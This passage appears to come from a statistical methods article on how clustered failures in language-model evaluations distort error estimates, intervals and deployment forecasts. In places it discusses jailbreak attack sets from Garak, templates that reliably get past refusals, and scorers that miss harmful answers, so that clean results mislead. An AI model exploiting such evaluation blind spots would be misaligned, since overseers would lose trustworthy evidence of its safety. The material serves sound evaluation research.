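This is called partial pooling. The distribution of cluster rates affects each estimate as much as a + b earlier queries that failed at the average rate would. Here a + b is 19, so the results from an application's own m queries get a weight of m/(m + 19), which is 34% for the first application and 98% for the second. If the first application had no failures in its 10 queries, its estimated failure rate would be 0.66% instead of 0.

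Partial pooling reduces the average error across applications, but it biases the estimates for unusual ones toward the average. If the first application does fail 10% of the time, its estimated failure rate will be too low until more of its queries have been tested. An evaluator who uses these estimates to find bad applications should also report the raw counts.

### Users, templates and applications together

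The beta-binomial model has one kind of cluster. To include several, an evaluator can add their effects on the log-odds scale:

ln(r/(1 − r)) = β + u + t + w

Here r is the failure rate for a particular combination of user, template and application, and β sets the rate for a typical combination. The terms u, t and w are random effects, meaning that each user, template and application has its own value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The evaluator estimates β and the standard deviation of each of the three distributions.

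A β of −5.3 corresponds to a failure rate of 0.5%. An application effect of 1 multiplies the odds of failure by 2.7, and a template effect of 1.5 multiplies them by 4.5. A query with both effects has a failure rate of 5.7%.

The same equation works for nested and crossed groups. If each user belongs to one application, two users of that application share w but have different values of u. If many users use the same template, all their queries with it share t. The three standard deviations show which source accounts for most of the clustering, although each estimate is unreliable when there are few groups of that type. For example, a test with 100 users and five templates provides little information about how much templates differ.

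Leaving out a level can make estimates less precise. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, used a linear version of this model to compare six small open language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With an effect for subject alone, the analysis did not account for all six language models answering the same questions, and the standard error of the difference between two of them was 1.57 percentage points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired comparison.

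### Predicting the rate of a new application

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 randomly chosen applications with 500 queries each and finds an average failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.05. The 95% interval for the average is narrow, from 0.86% to 1.14%. But under the beta distribution, about half of all applications have a failure rate below 0.1%, and one in 20 has a rate above 5.3%. The middle 95% of rates run from practically zero to 7.7%, which is the range to expect for an application the evaluator has not tested.

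Testing 4,000 applications would halve the interval for the average failure rate but hardly change the range for a new application, because that range comes from real differences between applications. Only evidence about the new application can narrow it. If 100 responses from that application contained no failures, for example, its expected failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.16%.

Engineers who test military equipment have a similar problem, because performance can change from day to day. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that a random effect for each test day can account for these changes and still allow conclusions about other days.

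Some evaluations don't need to generalise in this way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, proposes mixed models, which combine random effects with fixed quantities such as β. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The team analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the usual standard error made intervals too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because it included uncertainty from the choice of questions. It was valid for accuracy on the wider set, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals.

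That extra precision comes from extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. NIST also shows how the hierarchical model can distinguish two tasks with the same average score. The language models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. Compared with the argument task, the table task had more consistent answers to each question but more variation in scores between questions. The table task therefore has a higher ρ, so repeating its questions provides less information about new ones.

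### Agents and small tests

Hierarchical models are particularly useful for agents, which often either pass or fail every attempt at a task. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a set of these models developed at the UK AI Security Institute. They ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, and collected 11,650 results. Success rates were mostly close to 0 or 1. A beta distribution is U-shaped like this when a and b are both below 1, which implies a ρ above one third.

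Luettgau and colleagues estimated that a beta-binomial model would predict new GAIA data better than an otherwise identical binomial model. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found a similar improvement on a mathematics competition and a test of tool use, even though their simpler model already allowed for differences in task difficulty. The ranking of agents barely changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

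Agent tests are often small because each attempt is expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that intervals based on the normal distribution are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and they recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. If 1 of 20 independent queries fails, the normal distribution gives a 95% interval of −4.6% to 14.6% for the failure rate, while a Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally likely gives 1.2% to 23.8%.

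*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up to HiBayES at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. It reported that the bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, and that the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to it.

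Stable estimates are useful, but they can still be inaccurate. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. A strong prior keeps estimates stable even when it is wrong. The follow-up also reports less biased estimates from hierarchical models, but only for its question-and-answer benchmarks.

### The assumed distribution of cluster rates

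Predictions for new clusters depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. The three distributions below all have an average failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.05:

| Distribution of application failure rates | Median rate | Share below 0.1% | Share above 10% | Share above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.09% | 51% | 1.3% | 1 in 14 million |
| Normal on the log-odds scale | 0.35% | 20% | about 1% | about 1 in 13,000 |
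| A few applications always fail, the rest share one rate | 0.95% | none | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |

All three distributions give the same standard error for the average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives that standard error for repeated attempts at randomly chosen tasks, using only the mean and variance of the tasks' success rates. An evaluator who wants only the average therefore doesn't need to choose a shape for the distribution. Estimating how often a new application will fail more than half the time does require choosing one, and the answers in the table differ by a factor of about 7,000.

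More data would usually separate the first two distributions, which differ in the middle as well as the tail. The third is harder to detect. A test of 1,000 applications has a 60% chance of missing all of those that always fail. In that case, every application tested has the same failure rate, so the evaluator would find almost no clustering and calculate a 95% interval of about 0.92% to 0.98%, which excludes the true average. A clustered standard error would be misleading in the same way.

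Rare failures make even ρ hard to estimate. Suppose 200 applications with 100 queries each produce 10 failures in total. If every application has the same failure rate, there is an 80% chance that all 10 failures come from different applications. If the rates instead follow a beta distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, the chance is still about 64%. This is the most likely result in both cases, and observing it provides little evidence about which is true.

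When failures are only weakly clustered, fitting software can report no clustering at all, without any obvious warning. Mandujano Reyes simulated weakly clustered pass-or-fail data and found that the fit could set the variance between clusters to zero, which amounts to removing the random effects from the model. An evaluator who gets an estimated ρ of zero should therefore check how wide its interval is.

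A Bayesian prior can prevent a false estimate of zero, but it may strongly affect the result. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, sampled 25 responses to each prompt in a set of attacks that succeeded about 4% of the time. One statistical model they used for comparison gave each prompt a separate prior in which all success rates were equally likely, and it estimated a rate of 7%. Such a prior is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to each prompt's results, which matters a lot when most prompts have at most one success.

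One response is to repeat the analysis with a range of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the distribution of cluster rates by its average and by a + b, the strength of pooling, and allow a range of values for each. For example, an assessor might expect success rates of 80% to 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 earlier observations. The method then gives the highest and lowest results that any prior in those ranges would produce.

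They tested this on simulated data from four types of task, with 100 to 1,000 results for each and a true overall success rate of 58.6%. With the correct mix of tasks, the central estimate stayed between 57.4% and 58.2% when the prior changed, and the widest 90% interval included the true value. Their larger simulation is harder to interpret. With the correct mix, its reported central estimates (57.8% to 58.0%) lie below its reported 90% interval (58.3% to 60.2%), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Neither simulation involved rare failures, for which the choice of prior would matter more.

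### Clusters inferred from text

Fitting a hierarchical model requires knowing which queries belong together, and benchmarks often don't record this. Llewellyn and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute, infer the clusters from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They examined 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks with a statistic that is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters, and all 15 scored above 0.6.

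Their method treats the number of clusters as unknown. For each possible number, it groups the prompts with the most similar embeddings and gives every prompt in a group the same success rate. It then gives more weight to groupings that explain the results better. On four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool, the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the estimated number of clusters. They tested only two small, older models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B.

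They describe this ratio as the factor by which standard methods overstate the number of independent samples. By the design effect formula, this is correct for equal-sized clusters only if all prompts in a cluster succeed or fail together. Prompts that share a 50% success rate can still have different outcomes, so the overstatement for single responses may be smaller.

A more basic objection is that text clusters may not match the groups of prompts that fail together. Siska and colleagues found that prompts with similar wording seldom had similar results. Human labels may be no better. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned to GPQA-Diamond questions and their difficulty for language models.

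An evaluator can test whether text predicts failure. Llewellyn and colleagues fitted their model to four fifths of the data and predicted the rest. Compared with methods that ignored clusters, the main version of their model reduced the average error by 73% on one attack set for Mamba but by only about 4% on another. The usefulness of text similarity therefore varied widely between attack sets. Text similarity may also predict failure better for attack prompts than for other prompts, because people often write attack prompts as variations on one known weakness.

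The new intervals were narrower than the standard ones in all eight combinations of model and attack set, although fewer independent prompts would normally make them wider. On one set, the standard interval for Mamba was 22% to 40% and the new one was 24% to 28%. This is probably because the new method estimates the average rate of the clusters already in the test, and 25 responses per prompt measure those rates well. The method has no common distribution from which to draw a new cluster's rate, so its intervals don't cover the uncertainty about attacks that the benchmark left out.

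### Equal weights for clusters

A hierarchical model can also change which average the evaluator estimates. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It correctly answered about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions, or 78% of all questions. Their hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two groups' accuracy rates, and they call the simple average an overestimate.

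The simple average is right for a service whose traffic is 84% reasoning, like the test, and the hierarchical estimate is closer for a service whose traffic is split evenly between the two groups. Two groups provide very little information about how a third would perform. The prior put 95% probability on a standard deviation between groups below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although the two groups differ by about 1.8.

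Equal weighting also affects comparisons between models. Llewellyn and colleagues give every cluster the same weight, however many prompts it contains. On one attack set, the standard success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, but weighting clusters equally changed them to 26% and 24%. Most of the apparent difference between the models came from how many versions of each attack the benchmark contained. Equal weights make sense if the number of versions is arbitrary, but they would be wrong for a log of real attacks, where the counts reflect how often each attack is used.

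An evaluator can avoid the problem by estimating each cluster's rate with the hierarchical model and then weighting the rates by expected use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build these weights into their method. In their results, GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading test and 55% on another. Its overall success rate would be 87% if questions like those in the second test made up 10% of use, and 59% if they made up 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change in use would lower its overall rate only from 89% to 85%.

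Weighting by use doesn't fully solve the problem if cluster size and failure rate are related. The basic hierarchical model assumes that the failure rates of large and small clusters come from the same distribution. If the language model fails less often for heavy users, as in the earlier example of 10 heavy and 90 light users, pooling pulls the estimates for light users towards a rate that is too low for them. The evaluator can add cluster size as a predictor or fit the two groups separately.

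### Comparison with simpler methods

A clustered standard error is a useful check on a hierarchical model because it doesn't assume a particular distribution of cluster rates. Mandujano Reyes shows that the two methods agree on the uncertainty of an average if all pairs of questions within a cluster are equally related and the variance between clusters is constant. If they disagree, questions may be much more tightly correlated in some clusters than in others. The comparison is valid only if both methods estimate the same average, so the evaluator should first apply the same weights to both.

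A hierarchical bootstrap offers another check. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for texts grouped by author, which resamples the authors and then the texts within each author. The paper calls it more conservative than the cluster bootstrap. Its intervals are wider because differences between authors' observed rates already include some chance variation within authors, and resampling the texts adds more.

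*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a similar method for agents that operate computer applications. The method redraws the test scenarios within each application, then the settings and the individual runs. The applications stay fixed, so the interval describes performance on those applications and does not account for how much performance might differ on a new one.

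Both bootstraps build clusters only from the observed results, which limits how high a cluster's failure rate can be. A hierarchical model can predict rates beyond that limit, but those predictions depend on the distribution it assumes. For rare failures, an evaluator can rely less on that assumption by testing more applications, particularly those whose instructions or tools differ most from the ones already tested.

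## When no failures are observed

Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models measure clustering from how the observed failures are distributed, so they can't measure it when there are none. Every cluster's residual is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero, and every cluster bootstrap sample has a failure rate of zero. The estimate of the intra-cluster correlation ρ becomes 0 divided by 0. A beta-binomial model can't estimate ρ either, because its best fit is an average failure rate of zero, and at that rate every value of ρ fits equally well.

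How much a clean result proves nevertheless depends heavily on ρ, so the evaluator needs a figure that the test cannot supply.

### The chance of a clean result

When failures are clustered, a test is more likely to show no failures, because the same expected number falls in fewer clusters. A test with 21 templates and 25 prompts from each, for example, has 525 prompts, about the size of AdvBench. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.999^525, or 59%.

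Under the beta-binomial model, the chance that all m queries in one cluster succeed is the product of

(b + i)/(a + b + i)

for i from 0 to m − 1. With ρ = 0.1, a is 0.009 and b is 8.991, so a cluster of 25 has a 98.8% chance of being clean. All 21 clusters are clean 77% of the time.

Putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula gives a different answer. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 154, and the probability of observing no failures at a failure rate of 0.1% is 0.999^154, or 86%. The table compares the two methods at several values of ρ. The upper bounds are the highest failure rates at which the probability of observing no failures is still at least 5%.

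| ρ | Chance of a clean result at p = 0.1% | 95% upper bound, beta-binomial | 95% upper bound, effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 0.64% | 0.71% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 1.15% | 1.92% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 98% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The shortcut is inexact because the effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate. A cluster with ten failures adds far more to the variance than a cluster with one, but either rules out a result of zero failures. At ρ = 0.1, a cluster with any failures has two on average, so when no failures are observed, the 525 prompts are equivalent to about 259 independent ones rather than the effective sample size of 154.

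Even the correct ρ doesn't determine the exact chance of a clean result. Among all distributions of cluster rates with an average of 0.1% and a ρ of 0.1, that chance ranges from 62% to 82%. It is highest when about 1% of templates fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. It is lowest when one template in 10,000 always fails and the others each fail 0.09% of the time. The shortcut's 86% is above this range. If ρ is correct, failures are rare and clusters are of equal size, the shortcut overstates the chance of a clean result whatever the distribution, so its upper bound is too high.

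A ρ of 0.1 is also a strong assumption for a failure this rare. It means the standard deviation of the templates' failure rates is ten times their average, as might happen if a few templates reliably get past a model's refusals. Moderate differences between clusters of this size barely change the chance of a clean result. If the standard deviation equals the average, ρ is 0.001 and that chance rises by less than half a percentage point.

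### Runs of failures in the Klotz model

The carry-over model described earlier, in which λ is the chance that another failure follows a failure, comes from the statistician J. Klotz, who published it in 1973. For a run of n queries to be clean, the first must succeed, which has probability 1 − p. Each later query then follows a success, so it fails with probability (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance of a clean run is therefore

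(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

When λ equals p, a failure does not make the next query more likely to fail, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, independent queries have a 5% chance of producing no failures, which is the usual threshold for ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. That chance rises to 22% when λ = 0.5 and 86% when λ = 0.95.

At λ = 0.95, failures come in runs that average 20 queries. A test of 3,000 queries contains three failures on average but only 0.15 runs, and it is clean whenever it contains no run. Reducing the chance of a clean result back to 5% would take about 60,000 queries. The effective sample size shortcut again overcorrects. The design effect is about 39, which leaves 77 effective queries and a 93% chance of a clean result.

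When λ is 1, more queries don't help. Every query repeats the first outcome, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p for a test of any length. This is the same as drawing every query from a single cluster whose members either all fail or all succeed.

### An assessor who doubts independence

An evaluator rarely knows λ but may have some doubt that the queries are independent. Salako and Zhao work out how much this doubt should reduce confidence in a system that has passed every test. They use a Bayesian method to calculate the posterior probability that the failure rate is at or below a target.

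Before testing, the assessor states a prior for the failure rate and two probabilities: φ₁, that successive outcomes are negatively correlated, so that failures and successes tend to alternate, and φ₂, that they are positively correlated. Many joint distributions of p and λ fit these statements, which don't specify how strong any correlation is or which failure rates it goes with. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which means they prove which of these distributions gives the lowest confidence after a test with no failures and report that minimum.

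In the worst case, the positive correlation occurs at λ = 1 and at failure rates above the target, where a bad system would still be very likely to pass. The negative correlation occurs at λ = 0 and at rates below the target, where a good system would be less likely to pass than under independence.

Salako and Zhao use the example of a safety protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain, with a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, a standard calculation requires about 46,000 tests without failure for 99% confidence in that target. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors whose priors all have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Before testing, they are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation.

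At first, the conservative confidence stays close to the confidence calculated under independence. As more tests pass without a failure, the confidence under independence approaches 100%, while the conservative confidence grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. The two stay close longest for the assessor who began with the most confidence. Changing the probability of negative correlation has no visible effect, because a long run without failures is evidence against alternating outcomes.

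A simpler case shows why confidence falls. Suppose an assessor allows for three possibilities:

- a 70% chance that the tests are independent and the failure rate is 1 in 100,000
- a 25% chance that they are independent and the rate is 1 in 5,000
- a 5% chance that they are perfectly correlated and the rate is just above the target of 1 in 10,000

| Clean tests | Confidence in the target | Confidence if the assessor drops the third possibility |
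|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06% | almost 100% |

The early tests rule out the bad independent system, leaving the perfectly correlated system as the only alternative to the good one. The perfectly correlated system passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, whereas the good system should fail about ten times in a million independent tests. If a million tests produce no failures, the more likely explanation is that the tests could not have revealed one.

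Salako and Zhao write that this could happen in practice if the test inputs are all unusually easy, or if the method that checks the outputs misses failures. Both possibilities apply to language models. For example, a scoring model that never detects a certain kind of harmful answer would count no failures of that kind, however many prompts the evaluator ran.

### What the fall in confidence depends on

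Confidence declines to zero only if the assessor considers λ = 1 possible. If the assessor could rule out any λ above 0.95, a bad system would eventually fail during testing, and with priors like these three, confidence would approach 100% as failure-free queries accumulated. Drawing test prompts from many unrelated users and templates can help justify such a limit, although it would not expose a faulty scorer.

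The result is also a minimum over every possibility the assessor has not ruled out, so it does not describe what a typical assessor should believe. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the Klotz model keeps the strength of dependence constant. It therefore cannot represent a software update in the middle of testing or failures that recur at certain times.

Their prior also gives no weight to the possibility that the system is perfect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a companion paper, examine that case. They let the assessor make a weaker statement, namely a probability θ that the failure rate meets an ambitious engineering goal, without specifying the rest of the prior. If the goal is a failure rate of exactly zero and the target is b, conservative confidence no longer collapses. As clean tests accumulate, it rises towards

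θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ₂)

In their nuclear example, the assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults. With a 5% probability of positive correlation, the formula caps confidence at 93%, however many tests the system passes. To reach 99%, the assessor would have to start with a probability of positive correlation of about 0.7% or less.

A simple protection system may well be free of faults. The companion paper does not suggest the same of self-driving cars, because their software relies on machine learning to perform a complex task. Large language models are more like self-driving cars in this respect.

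If the assessor assumes the system cannot be perfect, a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. With an engineering goal of 1 failure in 100,000, an assessor who is certain of independence gets a 99% upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 after 100,000 tests without a failure. Salako and Zhao report that a 0.35% probability of positive correlation raises this bound to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times as high. The increase is abrupt because a 99% bound allows only 1% of remaining doubt, and testing never rules out perfect correlation. Once that possibility accounts for the whole 1%, only a very loose bound can hold with 99% confidence.

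An assessor who sees a few failures can sometimes reach higher confidence than one who sees none. If a failure occurs and successes follow it, λ cannot be 1, because perfectly correlated tests would all have failed or all have succeeded. Further successes can then bring confidence close to 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed. Confidence can rise this way only if the assessor's initial confidence in the system is strong enough. If the failures are isolated and the assessor initially thought positive correlation at least as likely as the system meeting the engineering goal, the conservative confidence is zero no matter how many successes follow.

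### False certification and Kaur's template

Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, uses no prior for the failure rate and instead calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate shows no failures on a test. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it is 73% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and 12% on the largest of the eight test sets reviewed, which has 2,100 questions.

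Those figures assume that the questions are independent. If the 2,100 questions came in 84 clusters of 25 with a ρ of 0.1, the chance of false certification would be 35% instead of 12%. Keeping it below 5% would take about 6,100 questions in clusters of 25, compared with about 3,000 independent questions.

Clustering also weakens Kaur's more encouraging conclusion that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A clean run of 520 independent prompts is nearly 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it should multiply the odds in favour of that rate by the same factor. With 21 clusters of 25 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the factor falls to 3.7. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run provides little evidence either way, with a factor of about 1.3 for independent prompts and 1.1 for clustered ones.

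Kaur acknowledges the problem, restricts the main results to approximately independent trials, and proposes a 22-field template for reporting a result with no observed failures. Besides the matching counts and responses per prompt discussed earlier, the template includes ρ (estimated from the run or given as an upper limit), the effective sample size, and two upper bounds on the failure rate, one assuming independence and one allowing for clustering.

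When a run has no failures, the evaluator cannot estimate ρ. Only the upper limit is available, and the evaluator must justify it with evidence from elsewhere. The template would be more useful if it also included the number of clusters and their sizes, so that readers could apply their own value of ρ.

Another field covers the perfectly correlated case. Kaur asks how often the same testing procedure finds the harm in a reference model known to be capable of it. If the scorer misses every failure, this rate will be close to zero, and readers will know to disregard the clean result. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate.

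None of the nine laboratory disclosures that Kaur reviewed reported the dependence structure of its results. They run from GPT-4's technical report in 2023 to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, so the finding does not cover more recent models.

### The Korn–Graubard interval

Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact binomial interval from which the rule of three follows. That interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual number of queries alongside an interval from a method that models the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

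For more than 25 years, survey statisticians have done what Kaur advises against. Graubard and Korn proposed the method in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) for surveys with few positive cases, and applied it to HIV prevalence and cocaine use. In their simulations, its intervals contained the true value more reliably than those from three alternatives, including one based on the normal distribution.

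Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, sets out the calculation. The evaluator first estimates the variance of the proportion p̂ with a method that allows for clustering. The effective sample size is then

p̂(1 − p̂)/variance

If there are few clusters, the evaluator reduces this figure further by multiplying it by the square of a ratio of two t-distribution quantiles. The evaluator then uses the Clopper–Pearson formula with the reduced size as the number of trials and p̂ times that size as the number of positive cases. In Ward's example, 1.58% of 45,710 visits to American doctors involved patients with congestive heart failure. The effective sample size was 8,959, and the interval ran from 1.33% to 1.86%. Ignoring the survey design would have given an interval of about 1.46% to 1.69%.

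When no failures are observed, both p̂ and its variance are zero, so the effective sample size is undefined. The method then uses the actual sample size instead. Ward gives a real example of 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44, none of whom had heart failure. The effective sample size is therefore set to 376, and the upper limit is 0.98%, the same as if the visits were independent.

Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set this procedure as the standard for the main US health statistics agency. They require the Korn–Graubard interval for complex surveys, calculated with the actual sample size when there are no events. A statistician must review any such estimate before publication. The review is sensible, but the published interval still does not account for clustering.

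Korn and Graubard anticipated this problem with an example, which Ashley, Lee and Barden quote in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*. A population is divided into clusters of 100 units. Every unit is positive in 10% of the clusters, and none is positive in the rest. A sample of ten whole clusters contains no positive units 35% of the time. When this happens, the method treats the 1,000 units as independent and gives an upper limit of 0.3%, although the true proportion is 10%.

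Ashley and colleagues at the US Government Accountability Office found the same weakness in simulated audits. In a design that oversampled a small part of the population, intervals missed the true value too often. The researchers traced the misses to samples in which the estimate was exactly 0 or 1 and the method defaulted to the actual sample size.

The disagreement with Kaur is partly about a technicality. Software calculates the Clopper–Pearson limits from the beta distribution, which allows fractional sample sizes, and *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) treats them as permissible. Kaur is right that the result is no longer exact. At ρ = 0.1, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 1.92% for the earlier test of 525 prompts, while the beta-binomial model gives 1.15%.

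An approximate correction is usually much better than none, as survey statisticians say, and their method needs only an estimate and its standard error. It works less well when the effective sample size is poorly estimated. Franco and colleagues simulated 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, ρ and other features, with 10,000 samples for each. With clustering, every type of interval they tested contained the true value less often than it should have. For the better types, the main cause was error in the estimated effective sample size. Estimating that size with a simple model of the clusters improved the results. They excluded samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their findings do not apply when no failures are observed.

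The Korn–Graubard interval is a reasonable choice when a test finds some failures. When the test finds none, the interval's standard version is riskier than Kaur's preferred beta-binomial model because it implicitly assumes independence. The beta-binomial model avoids that assumption only if the evaluator supplies a value for ρ.

### Bounds without an estimate of ρ

An evaluator can also get an upper bound on p without knowing ρ by counting clusters instead of queries. A cluster can have no failures only if its first query succeeds, which has probability 1 − p. With k independent clusters, the chance of observing no failures is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, whatever the dependence within clusters. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. This assumes that the clusters are a random sample and that each query has the same overall chance of failure.

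In Korn and Graubard's example, ten clean clusters give an upper bound of 26%, which includes the true 10%. For the test of 525 prompts, the bound depends on how many templates the evaluator used:

| Templates | Prompts per template | 95% upper bound for any ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 25 | 13.3% |
| 105 | 5 | 2.8% |
| 525 | 1 | 0.57% |

With one prompt per template, the evaluator can apply the rule of three to the full number of prompts without knowing how strongly prompts from the same template are related. If the test is already complete and has only 21 templates, a bound tighter than 13.3% requires outside evidence about ρ.

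Failures from an earlier version of the model may provide an estimate of ρ. If ρ was 0.1 for that version on the same templates, the beta-binomial bound on the new version's failure rate would be 1.15%. But the developer may have changed ρ along with the failure rate. Training that removes scattered errors but leaves one kind of jailbreak untouched would make the remaining failures rarer and more concentrated, and the bound based on the old ρ would then be too low.

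## From an evaluation sample to deployment scale

A developer who has estimated a failure rate usually wants to know how many failures to expect in deployment. Let F be the number of failures that N deployment queries actually produce, p the true failure rate and p̂ the estimate from the test. The forecast is Np̂, and its error has two parts:

F − Np̂ = (F − Np) − N(p̂ − p)

The term F − Np is deployment variation, which would remain even if the developer knew the true rate p exactly. The term N(p̂ − p) is estimation error, the test's error in the rate multiplied by the number of deployment queries N.

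### Where independence enters the forecast

If all queries are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

N²p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/N)

where n is the number of test queries. This formula rests on three premises:

- **Test queries are uncorrelated.** If they are clustered, the effective sample size replaces n, and estimation error grows.
- **Deployment queries are uncorrelated.** If they are clustered, an effective size replaces N in the fraction 1/N, and deployment variation grows.
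- **The test and the deployment have no clusters in common.** If they do share clusters, the two errors partly cancel, and the forecast is more accurate than the formula implies.

Clustering usually breaks the first two premises, which makes a forecast based on independence too narrow. The third works in the other direction.

### A forecast for a billion queries

Suppose a test has 100 templates with 100 queries each, and 20 of the 10,000 queries fail, giving an estimated failure rate of 0.2%. The developer expects a billion queries in deployment and so forecasts 2 million failures. Assume the deployment queries are divided equally among 10,000 applications, and the intra-cluster correlation ρ is 0.05 both for test queries from the same template and for deployment queries from the same application.

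Each margin below is 1.96 × N × √(p(1 − p)/effective size), using the design effect to find the effective size.

| Source of error | Effective size | 95% margin on 2 million failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment variation, independent queries | 1 billion | about 2,800 |
| Deployment variation, clustered by application | about 200,000 | 0.2 million |
| Estimation error, independent queries | 10,000 | 0.9 million |
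| Estimation error, clustered by template | 1,681 | 2.1 million |

A developer who treated the 0.2% as exact and the deployment queries as independent would report a margin more than 700 times too narrow. Most of that mistake comes from ignoring estimation error. A developer who included estimation error but ignored clustering would still report a margin less than half as wide as it should be.

Clustered variation in the deployment hardly matters here. The total margin is calculated by adding variances, not margins, so including this variation raises it by only about 9,000 failures. A larger deployment wouldn't reduce the margin relative to the forecast, since estimation error grows in proportion to N. For ten billion queries, the forecast would be 20 million failures with a margin of 21 million.

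A margin of 2.1 million around a forecast of 2 million includes negative counts, which are impossible. The symmetric interval is a poor approximation because the 20 failures provide only about as much information as 3.4 independent ones. The Korn–Graubard method, which uses the effective sample size in the exact binomial interval, gives a range of about 0.5 million to 5.5 million failures. If the test queries were independent, the exact interval would be 1.2 million to 3.1 million.

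Even a million test queries from the same 100 templates would leave a margin of nearly 2 million failures. Spreading the original 10,000 queries over 1,000 templates would cut the margin to about 1.1 million.

### How the forecast depends on its assumptions

A ρ of 0.05 is high for a failure rate of 0.2%. It means the templates' failure rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, five times their average. If the standard deviation equalled the average, ρ would be 0.002 and the margin of error from estimation would be 0.96 million, only slightly wider than under independence.

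The number of templates that produce failures in the test gives some evidence about whether failures are clustered or independent. Under a beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.05, the failures would come from about 7 of the 100 templates on average, compared with about 18 if they were independent.

A test organised by template doesn't measure how much applications differ, so using the same ρ for both is an assumption made for convenience. If each application used ten unrelated templates equally often, two of its queries would share a template a tenth of the time. The ρ within applications would then be 0.005, and the margin for deployment variation would fall from 0.2 million to 0.06 million. A faulty system prompt or search tool could instead raise the ρ within applications.

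The number of applications matters more. With 84 equal applications and a ρ of 0.05, deployment variation would be as large as estimation error. The 2,412 clients of the Alibaba model described earlier were equivalent to at most 36 clients of equal size. With 36 equal applications, the margin for deployment variation alone would be 3.3 million failures on a forecast of 2 million. The normal approximation fails when the margin exceeds the forecast, and the developer would do better to forecast the largest applications separately.

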